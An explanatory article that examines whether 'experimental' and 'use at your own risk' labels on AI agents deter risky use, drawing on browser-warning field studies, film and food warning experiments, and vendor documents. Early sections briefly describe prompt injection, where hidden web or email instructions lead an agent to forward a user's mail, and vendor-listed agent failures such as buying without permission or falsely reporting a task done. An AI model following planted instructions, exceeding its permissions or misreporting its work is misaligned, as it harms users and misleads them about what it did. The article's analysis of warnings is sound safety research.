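# Do "Experimental, Use at Your Own Risk" Labels on AI Tools Deter or Attract Risky Use?

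## What the labels say and what they could do

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a user, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing files. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all offer agents to the public and attach some cautionary text, such as the word "experimental", a list of dangers or a statement that people use the tool at their own risk. It is an open question whether such text deters dangerous use, encourages it or does neither. Few experiments appear to have tested "experimental" labels on agents directly, so most of the evidence comes from warnings on films, food and web browsers, studies of chatbots and coding agents, and liability law.

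An agent on a Windows computer can click, type and scroll in apps much as a person would, and it can get permission to read and change files in folders such as Documents and Pictures, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Google's browser agent can fill shopping carts, book travel and, with the user's consent, sign in to websites with saved passwords, according to *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, can run any command on its host computer and can message anyone if its owner connects WhatsApp.

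A program that only answers questions mostly does harm when a person believes its answer and acts on it, and that person has a chance to check first. An agent acts without waiting for that check. The mistakes Google lists for its own agent include completing a purchase without permission and confirming that a task is done when it isn't. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Such instructions can make a chatbot with no access to anything give a strange answer, but they can make an agent signed in to the user's mail forward that mail to a stranger.

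Someone using a chatbot can be careful one answer at a time, but someone using an agent has to take much of that care during set-up, when deciding which accounts to connect, which computer to use and whether the agent must ask before it acts. People often see a label at about that point, so it could influence more decisions than a line of small print under a chat window.

A permission prompt is a question an agent asks the user before it takes an action. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Claude Code also has a bypass mode, in which it acts without permission prompts. Users can turn this mode on with a switch whose name includes the word "dangerously". In a third mode, called "auto", a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenClaw's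 default for a single trusted user is to run commands without asking, which is roughly the setting that Claude Code users get only after a warning.

### Four kinds of text

These are four kinds of text, though people tend to call them all "the warning". There is no reason to expect the four to have the same effect.

A status label, such as "experimental", "beta" or "research preview", describes how finished a product is. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* calls the agent "an experimental feature in early development". Status labels don't specify a danger, and makers use the same words for very different problems. Microsoft's guidance on preview and experimental AI models associates the terms with uneven response quality, interruptions and features that change without notice. Microsoft also labels the Windows setting for agents "experimental", and the risks it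 lists there include stolen data and malware. A user who has learned from the preview models that "experimental" means "sometimes slow" could underestimate the risks of turning on that setting.

A tool's stated status can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for one subscription plan. In recent versions, most interactive sessions start in auto mode by default.

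In a warning label, the maker names a danger and advises or urges people to avoid it. For Claude Code's bypass mode, Anthropic writes "Only use this mode in isolated environments", because the agent cannot damage the user's main system there. Some warnings are more about the user than the set-up. Microsoft at first told Windows users to "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications", as Windows Central reported in *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. Its support page now recommends that users read the information and understand those implications, but no longer tells people who don't understand them to leave the feature off.

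An information label states a fact about a product without advising anyone what to do. While bypass mode is active, the status bar in Claude Code shows only the words "bypass permissions on". In the pop-up for the Windows agent setting, Microsoft gives slightly more detail, telling users that it is still testing the features and that they "may impact the performance or security of your device", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*. The "Elevated Risk" tag that OpenAI puts on some features of ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent Codex is a borderline case. The tag itself only informs, but on the Codex settings screen OpenAI also explains when the access is appropriate, which is advice. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) contains no data on how the tag affects users' choices.

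A disclaimer is a statement in which a maker declines responsibility or denies making a promise. One example is "Use Copilot at your own risk", from the terms of use that Microsoft (2025) put into effect in October of that year. Microsoft has since said that a nearby line, which describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", needs updating, as ITPro reported in *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. The "own risk" line is older than Copilot's ability to act. Nearly the same words appear in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, which covered a search chatbot and an image generator. When Microsoft added agent features to the Copilot terms, it also added a sentence making users "solely responsible for those Actions". That sentence assigns responsibility for the results but doesn't help users avoid bad ones.

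Makers rarely keep the four separate. In one short paragraph about its browser agent, Google calls the feature experimental (a status label), urges careful use to prevent harmful results (a warning), and tells users they are responsible for what the agent does, including purchases (a disclaimer). If people behaved differently after reading the paragraph, nobody could tell which statement had caused the change.

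### NVIDIA's notice, line by line

The chip company NVIDIA runs a demonstration called Build-A-Claw, in which people install and try OpenClaw. NVIDIA's notice for the demonstration is fuller than most and contains all four kinds of text.

| Part of the notice | Content | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Quick Start Safety Check" | Run the demo only on a fresh or virtual machine that holds no personal data or passwords | Warning |
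| Same block | Whoever installs the demo takes responsibility for all third-party components, including a review of their licences and security | Disclaimer |
| "What You're Getting?" | "AS IS", with no warranties or guarantees | Disclaimer |
| Same block | A demo of "experimental AI agent capabilities", not ready for production | Status |
| Same block | Users must add security measures that fit their own situation | Between warning and disclaimer |
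| "Key Risks with AI Agents" | Leaked data, malicious code, unapproved actions such as deleting files, prompt injection | Information |
| "Security Best Practices" | Isolate the machine, use test accounts, vet add-ons, lock down access, limit the network, revoke all access afterwards | Warning |
| "Lab Participant Acknowledgement" | Users are "solely responsible" for their configuration; NVIDIA denies responsibility for harm as far as the law allows | Disclaimer |

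The clean-machine rule is a safety instruction. Users can follow it, and observers can check whether they did. It works even if the agent misbehaves, because the agent has no personal data to leak. The advice to create test accounts works the same way, since a hijacked agent can send messages only from accounts that nobody relies on.

"AS IS" is different because it gives users no instruction to follow, so reading it does not change how dangerous the agent is. It may change who pays for an accident, which is a matter for the courts.

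The two kinds of text appear together under the heading "Safety Check", which seems like a real defect. A reader in a hurry finds an instruction that takes some effort but is doable (find an empty machine) next to a duty that few people could carry out, since reviewing the security of every third-party component is a job for a specialist. The line about adding appropriate security measures has the same problem, because it doesn't say which measures are appropriate.

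More fundamentally, the clean-machine rule takes away much of what makes a personal agent useful, since people want an assistant that reads their mail and knows their calendar. This doesn't matter in a supervised lab session. At home, following the rule makes the agent safe but of little practical use, so anyone who wants a real assistant has to break it. NVIDIA offers a compromise by telling users to give the agent only the specific data they want it to reach, but choosing that data takes judgement that a newcomer lacks.

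The notice also competes with NVIDIA's own advertising. NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws* invites visitors to try OpenClaw "without the security layer" and calls this "the fastest way to get started". That version runs on a rented cloud computer, which fits the clean-machine rule, but the wording presents the missing protection as a convenience. For NemoClaw, its own package for running such agents, NVIDIA promises a place to experiment "without risk", then warns further down the page that running autonomous agents "involves inherent risks". Any real-world measurement of a label's effect also includes the effect of advertising like this.

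### What a label could do

A label could deter people by making them want the tool less, which researchers call the tainted-fruit effect. It could also make them want the tool more, which is called the forbidden-fruit effect. The usual explanation for this is reactance, the urge to win back a freedom that feels threatened. A label on an AI agent could also attract people who take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". Or the label could change nothing, because people don't read it or have already read the same sentence on many other products.

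A label can also change who uses a tool without changing how any one person behaves. This selection effect can be very misleading. As an invented example, suppose 5,000 people see a download page and 1,000 install the agent, of whom 800 are cautious and 200 are bold. Risky use means running the tool in a way that exposes the user or others to serious harm, for example with full access to real accounts and no checks. Suppose 5% of the cautious users and half of the bold ones do this. The maker then adds a label that deters half of the cautious users and none of the bold ones. In a second version of the example, the label also attracts 50 bold people who would not otherwise have installed the agent.

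| | No label | Label deters the cautious | Label also attracts the bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious installers | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Bold installers | 200 | 200 | 250 |
| Risky users | 140 | 120 | 145 |
| Risky users as a share of installers | 14% | 20% | 22% |
| Risky users as a share of all who saw the page | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

In the last column, installations have fallen by more than a third but the number of risky users has risen, even though nobody in the example became more careless.

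Labels might also change how people behave. A user who reads NVIDIA's notice may decide to run the tool on a spare laptop. Another may think that clicking "accept" was precaution enough, and take less care than someone who never saw a label. Labels can also affect what the maker does. OpenAI has committed to removing the "Elevated Risk" tag from a feature once its safeguards are good enough for general use, which makes the tag a public reminder of unfinished work. A maker could also treat the label as a substitute for that work. These effects can happen at once and partly cancel out, so a label may have had an effect even if a study finds no overall change.

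### Wanting, intending, choosing and using dangerously

Researchers who ask whether a warning "works" may ask people how much they want a product or whether they intend to use it, record whether people choose it by installing, buying or clicking, or look at whether people then use it dangerously. For an agent, that last measure requires finding out what accounts it can reach, what machine it runs on and whether it asks before acting.

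People often want tools they don't plan to use. When Google introduced Gemini Agent, it required a subscription to its AI Ultra plan and an address in the United States, so people who had no way of getting it could still report great enthusiasm for it in a survey. Even some people who intend to use a tool never do. For example, the Windows agent setting is off by default, and only an administrator of the computer can turn it on, so some people who mean to enable it won't.

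The widest gap is between choosing a tool and using it dangerously. Download counts don't distinguish a person who installs OpenClaw on an empty virtual machine from one who installs it on the laptop with the family's tax records. In Claude Code, turning on bypass mode is a separate decision from installing the program, and a user can make it months later or never. A label could easily push installations and dangerous use in opposite directions. For example, a vivid warning with a clear instruction to use a spare machine might raise installations and lower the number of people who get hurt.

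Random assignment doesn't remove the problem. If an experimenter shows the label to a randomly chosen half of a large group, the two halves are alike at the start, but the people who install the tool in each half are not, because the label affects who installs. In the middle column of the invented example, the label reduces risky use among everyone who saw the page, even though the rate among installers rises from 14% to 20%. Comparing only installers would wrongly suggest that the label makes people reckless. The rate among everyone who saw the page is the better measure of whether the label protects people, but it is much harder to obtain because researchers have to follow people past the download and look at how they set up the tool. Film experiments usually measure only whether people want or choose a film, and browser studies can record whether someone went past a warning, but neither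 measures how a person would configure an agent afterwards.

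## How a warning deters: evidence from web browsers

Web browsers offer the strongest evidence that a warning can stop someone, because browser makers have recorded what people did after millions of warnings. The warnings worked better than many security researchers expected. But the effective ones had features that "experimental, use at your own risk" lacks, and a model from product safety research helps to identify those features.

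### The steps between a warning and an action

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues developed the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model, in which a source sends a warning through a channel, such as a printed label or a pop-up, to a receiver. The receiver has to notice the warning, pay attention long enough to take it in, understand it, believe it, feel that complying is worth the effort, and then comply. Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* describes processing that continues from one stage to the next unless something blocks it. Even small losses add up, so if four in five people got past each of five stages, only about a third would act on the warning.

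*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as "DANGER", a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure to it, and instructions for avoiding it. A designer can leave out a part that the others make obvious. "Experimental, use at your own risk" has something like a signal word ("risk") but lacks the other three parts, and a reader can't guess them from the label.

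The phrase can fail at every stage. People are most likely to notice a warning that appears close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with. A user of an AI agent may see the label on the download page but not face the hazard until connecting a mailbox three weeks later.

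A user who notices the label still can't tell from "experimental" what the danger is. Wogalter and colleagues recommend explicit wording, such as "Severe lung injury can result" instead of a vague mention of injury. An equivalent warning for an agent might be "a web page could make this agent forward your email to a stranger".

People also have reason to doubt the warning, because the company that writes "use at your own risk" is usually also advertising the tool. They have seen similar wording on plenty of products that never hurt them, and may reasonably take it for a formality. The warning also takes effort to follow, since the only obvious way to comply is to give the tool up. The phrase doesn't include a safer way to use the tool, so even a reader who wants to be careful doesn't know what to do.

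In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) used C-HIP to find the stage at which browser warnings fail. They told 60 participants that the study was about online shopping and had them buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own cards. Meanwhile, the researchers sent them phishing emails, which imitate a company to steal passwords. Participants who clicked the links saw one of three warnings, or none. Firefox's warning and Internet Explorer's "active" warning interrupted users and let them choose whether to leave or continue. Internet Explorer's "passive" warning was a small box that offered no choices.

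| | Firefox, active | Internet Explorer, active | Internet Explorer, passive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Saw a warning | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Read one completely | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Understood its meaning | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Understood the choices | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Entered details on a fake site | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Nine of the ten people who got no warning entered their details, so the passive box made no measurable difference. The box could take up to five seconds to appear, and if the user was typing by then, the keystrokes dismissed it. A status label beside a product's name is much like that box, since it doesn't interrupt anyone or require a decision about it.

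All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they hadn't trusted it. One of the three trusted the warning but reasoned that the danger "couldn't be that bad" because there was an option to proceed. Someone could easily reason the same way about an agent that a large company offers to the public.

The table also shows that C-HIP's stages are not a strict sequence, because more Firefox users understood their warning than read all of it. Two Internet Explorer users never read the warning. They closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times, then gave up, believing that the sites were broken. Closing the window kept them off the fake site, so they were safe without understanding the warning. A label on an agent doesn't protect people who don't read it, because they carry on with the installation.

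### Twenty-five million warnings

People in a laboratory may ignore a warning because they feel safe there or want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* by using data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share statistics with the browser makers. The data covered 25,405,944 warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013. The main measure was the click-through rate, the share of displayed warnings that users dismiss to continue.

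Both browsers warned about phishing sites and sites that could infect a computer with malware, using a list that Google maintains and that was very rarely wrong. They also showed "connection warnings", which researchers call SSL warnings, when they couldn't verify that a site was what it appeared to be. This can mean that an attacker is intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has just set something up incorrectly, and the browser usually can't tell which.

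| Click-through rate | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware warning | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warning | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Connection warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

For five of the six warnings, most users turned back. This is strong evidence against the view that people always ignore warnings, because it comes from real browsing and the users who volunteer their data are, if anything, probably less cautious than average.

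Agent makers use "at your own risk" as a caution, but Chrome used it in the link for bypassing a malware or phishing warning, which read "Proceed at your own risk". Chrome users clicked through more often than Firefox users, whose link read "Ignore this warning", but the two browsers differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference to the wording.

One cause of the 70.2% figure is that connection warnings were often false alarms, so people who had seen a few could reasonably expect the next to be false. Part of the 37-point gap between the browsers also came from differences in how they showed warnings and which ones were counted. Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. That person has a click-through rate of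 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way past connection warnings on certain important sites, such as PayPal, and the click-through rate excludes those warnings. Their exclusion could explain up to 15 points of the gap.

In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested how much the warning's design mattered by showing a copy of Firefox's connection warning to randomly chosen Chrome users. This lowered the click-through rate from 67.9% to 56.1%. Allowing for an extra pop-up in the real Firefox, they estimated that design accounted for between a third and a half of the gap between the two browsers' click-through rates. Adding a drawing of a policeman to Chrome's own warning didn't lower the rate (68.9%), and a drawing of a criminal barely did (66.5%). Requiring a second click had almost no effect, since 98% of the people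 who made the first click also made the second.

Very few users looked for more information. They clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's connection warnings, and Akhawe and Felt recorded nobody opening "Technical Details" in Firefox's warnings. If people who turn on the Windows agent setting behave like browser users, hardly any will go beyond the pop-up to Microsoft's support page.

Chrome users did seem to pay some attention to the warnings, though. They clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer, the most common error, but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate. People who weren't reading at all should have clicked through both at about the same rate. Akhawe and Felt also saw signs of fatigue in the data, because users dismissed the most common error fastest.

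### Technically skilled users

Early users of AI agents tend to be comfortable with software, so it matters whether skilled people heed warnings. Akhawe and Felt did not measure skill directly. They assumed, without testing it, that people were more skilled if they ran Linux or chose a "nightly" version of the browser, a test version that changes every day and is meant for developers and enthusiasts.

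| Click-through rate | Firefox malware | Firefox phishing | Chrome malware | Chrome phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows users | 7.1% | 8.9% | 23.5% | 17.9% |
| Linux users | 18.2% | 34.8% | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| Standard version | 7.2% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Nightly version | 7.1% | 25.9% | 54.8% | 20.4% |

Linux users ignored three of the four warnings more often than Windows users did, and the fourth less often. Nightly users were far more likely than others to ignore two of the warnings and about as likely to ignore the other two.

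Some of this may be good judgement. Little malware targets Linux, so Linux users have some reason to ignore a malware warning. But Linux doesn't protect anyone from typing a password into a fake site, and the gap was largest for Firefox's phishing warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may trust their own computers more, feel curious about the blocked site or find warnings patronising. In their laboratory study, Egelman and colleagues saw a similar trend among Internet Explorer users, with the more experienced ones more likely to ignore the warning. The Firefox group showed no such trend because everyone in it obeyed. With 20 people per group, this is only weak evidence that a good enough warning can work on experts too.

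The nightly users are especially relevant because they had already accepted a status label. Like people who install an "experimental" agent, they had chosen a version that its makers don't recommend to ordinary users. If such people also heed later warnings less, click-through rates for the general public would overstate how well warnings work on an agent's first users. Even so, nightly users turned back from most of the warnings in three of the four columns.

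### The Chrome redesign

*Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google's researchers then tried to fix the connection warning. They wanted users to understand the threat or, if that failed, at least to turn back.

The old text mentioned "a certificate issued by an entity that is not trusted". The new one had the title "Your connection is not private" and one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. By a standard readability formula, the reading level fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh grade. The new layout made the button for turning back bright blue and moved the link for going on behind another link marked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", meaning that users should be able to see which option the designers recommend without reading the text.

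In the summer of 2014 they tested the text and the layout separately, on randomly chosen users of pre-release versions of Chrome.

| Version | Share of warnings that users heeded |
| --- | --- |
| Old text, old layout | 30.9% |
| New text, old layout | 32.1% |
| New text, new layout | 58.3% |
| New text, new layout, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text alone made almost no difference, and nearly all of the gain came with the layout. When Google released the new warning to everyone, users heeded 62% of warnings, up from 37%. The share was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone is unlikely to explain the increase. Some users may have missed the "Advanced" link and believed they had no way to proceed, but Felt and colleagues monitored Google's help pages for such complaints and found none.

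The new Chrome text hardly improved comprehension. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short online surveys that showed the text of different browsers' warnings. In one question, people chose whether ignoring the warning while checking their email might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email, which is the right answer. The share who got it right was 37.7% with the old Chrome text and 49.2% with the new text, about what guessing would produce. Asked what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website, only 18% chose their bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most chose "All of the above", which included the documents on their own computer. With every version of the text, people sensibly rated an attack as more likely while paying bills than while watching films.

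So users obeyed the new warning much more often without understanding it much better. A small study, *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), gives an example. Researchers watched adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities respond to security notifications, and five of them chose "Back to safety" on a connection warning. One of the five had said she would click the link to continue, but when the researchers asked what the link did, she didn't know.

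A browser warning can work even if users obey it without understanding it, because the safe action is a single click that the designers have already worked out. The same approach could work for an agent wherever one button makes the user safer, such as one that starts the agent in an isolated environment. It can't help someone decide which mailbox to connect or whether to trust an add-on. Those decisions take some understanding of what can go wrong, which the best-tested warning in this literature failed to give people.

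### Reputation and a clean record

*Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, explains why Google lets users ignore malware warnings. Without that option, a determined user might turn off the protection altogether or open the same site in another browser that doesn't block it. The makers of AI agents face a similar problem, since a user who finds one agent too restrictive can install another.

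The researchers suspected that people ignore warnings about sites they already trust. They looked at 3,875,758 malware warnings in Chrome from early 2014. Users bypassed 25.4% of them when the site was in their browsing history and 13.1% when it wasn't. The daily rate ranged from about 9% to 17% for new sites and from about 16% to 54% for familiar ones. The researchers couldn't determine why the rate for familiar sites varied so much.

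They also ran a survey experiment in which people imagined seeing the warning on YouTube or on an obscure blog. In the basic version, 37% said they would continue to YouTube and 3% to the blog. Many thought that a site like YouTube couldn't be dangerous, so the warning had to be a mistake. Others trusted their own equipment. One wrote, "I use Linux I'm not afraid of anything." Because the situation was imagined, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the large difference between the two sites fits the field data.

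Many participants didn't realize that attackers can break into a respectable site and use it to spread malware. Chrome's warning covered this in a sentence that began "Even if you have visited this website safely in the past", but people either didn't read it or weren't convinced by it.

Users can easily misunderstand prompt injection in the same way. An agent from a careful company can work well for weeks and then read a web page with hidden instructions, so neither the maker's name nor the absence of accidents so far is a reliable way to judge the danger. A label that seemed believable on the first day may also seem less so after three months without an accident. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents, but it follows naturally from the browser results.

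What other people say about a warning can matter as much as its text. On February 4, 2013, Chrome displayed malware warnings on several major news sites because of a problem at an advertising network. The network called it a false alarm, news outlets repeated this, and users clicked through 15% of that day's warnings. A similar incident occurred five days later, but this time news stories and social media posts urged people to take the warnings seriously, and users clicked through 8%. Almuhimedi and colleagues treat the comparison as an anecdote, and two days are weak evidence. It may still be relevant to AI agents, because people hear about them from enthusiastic friends and online videos at least as often as from the maker's safety page.

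### How far the browser results carry over

Browsers have changed their warnings many times since 2015, so these results are historical, and 70.2% can't be taken as Chrome's rate today. There appear to be no comparable field studies since 2024. Google (2024) reported that more detailed download warnings, with separate designs for "suspicious" and "dangerous" files, led users to bypass fewer warnings and to heed them faster, but it published no figures. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would ask for permission before a user's first visit to any public site without an encrypted connection. In a trial of that setting, Google (2025) found that the median user would see fewer than one such warning a week. That helps judge how tiresome the warnings will be, but it doesn't show how many people will obey them.

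Even with newer numbers, a browser warning would be an imperfect guide to a label on an agent. A browser warning interrupts a single act at the moment of danger. A user who turns back loses only one web page, can often find another that will do, and is then safe from that site without further care. A label on an agent covers months of use. A user who decides against installing the agent loses the whole tool, while one who installs it despite the label has to keep being careful with every account and add-on.

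Google gains nothing when a Chrome user visits a site full of malware, so its warning is easy to believe, but an agent's maker is warning people about a product it wants them to use. Malware warnings were also nearly always right about the page in question. An agent labelled "experimental" will do no harm on most days, so in that respect its label is closer to Chrome's old connection warning, which most people ignored.

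The AI warnings most like browser warnings are those about a particular setting, such as the warning for Claude Code's bypass mode or the pop-up for the Windows agent setting. Each appears when the user is deciding whether to proceed, and declining is easy. But a click-through rate, like a download count, would not distinguish risky use from safe use, since a developer who clicks past the bypass-mode warning on an isolated machine is doing exactly what Anthropic advises.

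## Whether warnings make a product more wanted

Hardly anyone wants to visit a malware site, so we can learn little from browser warnings about whether a warning can make something more attractive. Violent films, video games and fatty food are better test cases, because people enjoy them and know that others disapprove. Psychologists have used all three to test whether warnings make people want a product more (the forbidden-fruit effect) or less (the tainted-fruit effect).

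There is decent evidence that warnings make violent films and games more appealing to young people who read short descriptions of them. The evidence is much weaker for adults, for realistic packaging and for what people actually choose. Even so, writers often cite this research as proof that warnings backfire.

### Two theories of forbidden fruit

In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm set out the theory of reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. People can win it back directly, by doing the forbidden thing. *Beyond Healthiness* explains that they can also do so indirectly, by coming to find the forbidden option more attractive and the alternatives less so. So a warning could make someone want a product more without making them take it.

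If reactance is at work, advice should provoke more of it than a plain fact. Advice from an authority should provoke the most, because an authority puts more pressure on people to comply. The effect should be larger in people who generally dislike being told what to do.

Commodity theory, as Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012) describe it in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, holds that people value a thing more if they believe it is unavailable or takes a lot of effort to get, even if nobody gives them an order. Either theory could explain why an age limit makes teenagers want to see a film more, since the limit both tells them what to do and makes the film harder to get.

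On Brehm's account, "use at your own risk" gives users little to rebel against, because it leaves the decision entirely to them. Microsoft's original advice to turn on the Windows agent setting only "if you understand the security implications" comes closer to a restriction, because it implies that some people should leave it off. Commodity theory applies to limited access, which can accompany the label, as when Google limited who could get Gemini Agent. If people wanted that agent more, the reason could have been the limited access rather than the word "experimental".

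### Violent films

Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published the best-known experiments in 1996. College students read one-paragraph descriptions of invented television films and rated how much they wanted to watch them. An information label stated that the film contained some violence, and a warning label added "viewer discretion is advised", according to a summary by Wren, in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*. Warnings raised interest in violent films more than information labels did. The effect was especially strong when the warnings came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health, and in students who agreed with statements such as "if I am told what to do, I often do the opposite". Reactance theory predicts all of these results.

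Bushman repeated the comparison in 2006 with 900 people aged 9 to 77. Decock and Van Looy (2011) report in *Forbidden or Promising Fruit?* that people again wanted to watch violent programmes more if the description carried a warning than if it carried an information label or no label. They point out that Bushman put no labels on non-violent programmes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would make a dull programme more attractive.

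Bushman and Joanne Cantor (2003) combined the results of earlier experiments on films, television, games and music in a meta-analysis. According to Gosselt and colleagues, it found that ratings and warnings made products less attractive to children under 8, more attractive from then until about the age of 22, and less attractive again after that. The average effect size was small among males (0.25) and practically zero among females (0.003). If the same pattern held for software, a warning would mainly attract young men and would put off many of the other people who saw it.

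These experiments measured how much people said they wanted to watch something, often a film that didn't exist. Hamilton (1994), in *Marketing Violence*, studied real audiences, using viewing figures for 2,295 films that American networks showed in prime time between 1987 and 1993. Only 44 of them carried a notice advising viewer discretion. Fewer children aged 2 to 11 watched those films than watched films without a notice, after allowing for other influences on audience size. Hamilton attributes this to parents acting on the notices. A label can therefore reduce use without making the user want the product less, if someone else controls access to it. For an AI agent, that person might be a company's IT administrator, who reads "experimental" and blocks the installation.

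### The cream-cheese experiment

Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, measured both what people wanted and what they chose. He told 360 psychology students, half of them women, that they were helping to evaluate cream cheese. Each student saw a full-fat cheese, a "light" one and a fat-free one. Bushman randomly split the students into three equal groups. The first saw no labels. The second saw an information label, which for the full-fat cheese read "In this product, 90% of the calories come from fat". The third saw the same sentence followed by a warning that, according to the Surgeon General, fatty food increases the risk of heart disease.

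The students rated from 1 to 10 how much they wanted to taste each cheese, and then picked one to eat on a small bagel. The labels had no significant effect on how much the students wanted the light and fat-free cheeses, so the full-fat ratings are the interesting ones. The table gives a t-value for each comparison. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference. In this experiment, a difference is statistically significant if its t-value is above about 1.97.

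| Comparison | Wanting the full-fat cheese | Choosing a cheese to eat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information label and no label | Information group wanted it less (2.56) | Information group chose lower-fat cheeses (2.06) |
| Warning label and no label | No significant difference (0.85) | Warning group chose lower-fat cheeses (2.30) |
| Warning label and information label | Warning group wanted it more, but not significantly (1.72) | No significant difference (0.24) |

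Bushman ended the paper by writing that warning people about unhealthy products "may only make them want the products more". Others have repeated this as a finding. For example, *Changes in adolescents’ and parents’ intakes of sugar-sweetened beverages, fruit and vegetables* cites the experiment as finding that warnings made people want to eat more fatty products, and suggests this may be why a health programme had the opposite of its intended effect on mothers' soft drink intake.

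The experiment didn't find that the warning made students want the full-fat cheese more. Warned students wanted it slightly less than students who saw no label and more than students who saw the information label, but neither difference was significant. The order of the groups follows from the t-values in the table. The three groups were the same size and Bushman used one estimate of uncertainty for all the comparisons, so the t-values are proportional to the gaps between the groups' averages. The t-value for no label versus information (2.56) is about the sum of the other two (1.72 and 0.85), so the warned group's average was between the other two.

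Bushman predicted in advance that warned students would want the cheese more than informed ones. The 1.72 would have been significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. But this would only show that a warning reduces desire less than a plain fact does. Someone deciding whether to put a warning on an unlabelled product needs the comparison with no label, which shows no sign of a forbidden-fruit effect.

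The usual summary also leaves out what the students ate. Both labels led them to choose lower-fat cheeses, and the warning did so about as well as the information label. Yet in the ratings, only the information label lowered their desire, while the warning had no clear effect compared with no label. Similarly, a survey might show that a warning on an AI agent made people keener on it, even though fewer of them installed it.

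Bushman suggests that warnings can influence people considerably when they have an easy alternative that is nearly as good. His students could choose light cream cheese. For an AI agent, the alternative might be a version that asks before it acts or that can't reach real accounts. If the only alternative is no agent at all, as with many "use at your own risk" notices, a warning is much less likely to change what people do.

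Makers of agents can't safely replace warnings with facts alone. Bushman limits his case for information labels to risks that are credible and familiar. Most people have heard about fat and heart disease, so they can infer the risk from a label that says a cheese is 90% fat. They probably won't think of prompt injection when they read that an agent can open web pages and send email.

The experiment has other limits. Reactance is only one possible explanation of the ratings, because Bushman didn't measure it. He thought questions about threats to freedom would give away the purpose of the study. His warning also cited an authority and mentioned a personal health risk, and either could have caused any resentment. Men chose fattier cheeses than women, and this difference was about three times as large as the effect of the warning.

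### Short descriptions and real covers

Gosselt and colleagues had a different objection to the film experiments. Most of these experiments paired a very prominent label with very little information about the product. Bushman described each film in one paragraph and put the label in bold capitals between asterisks. In an experiment by Simmons (1992), British students saw a list of nine rock albums and a sentence saying that one was the only album "declared legally obscene in Great Britain". They ranked that album as more attractive than other students did, but they knew little about it beyond its title and the label.

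Peter Christenson's 1992 experiment was an exception. He showed 145 children aged 11 to 15 real album covers, some with the ordinary "Parental Advisory" sticker for explicit lyrics. The sticker made the albums less attractive. In a second study, he told the children that the sticker was there and what it said, and he still found no forbidden-fruit effect.

Gosselt and colleagues then ran a much larger test in Dutch schools, with 322 children aged 9 to 11 and 335 aged 13 to 15. On a laptop, each child saw the covers of ten real DVDs or games, most of them unfamiliar. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of eight groups, which determined the official symbols on six of the covers. The groups differed in the age rating (none, all ages, 12 or 16) and in whether the covers also had three content symbols, for violence, sex and bad language. One group saw no symbols. Symbols appeared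 in their normal size and place. The children answered four questions about each cover, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 10.

The age ratings made no difference. The average score was 6.00 with no rating, 6.02 when the child was old enough for the product and 6.01 when the child was too young. Scores were slightly lower with the content symbols (5.94) than without them (6.08), a difference just short of significance. Among the younger children alone, the drop from 6.45 to 6.12 was significant. The researchers also found no forbidden-fruit effect among the 270 children who scored high on both reactance and thrill-seeking, the group in which it should be easiest to find.

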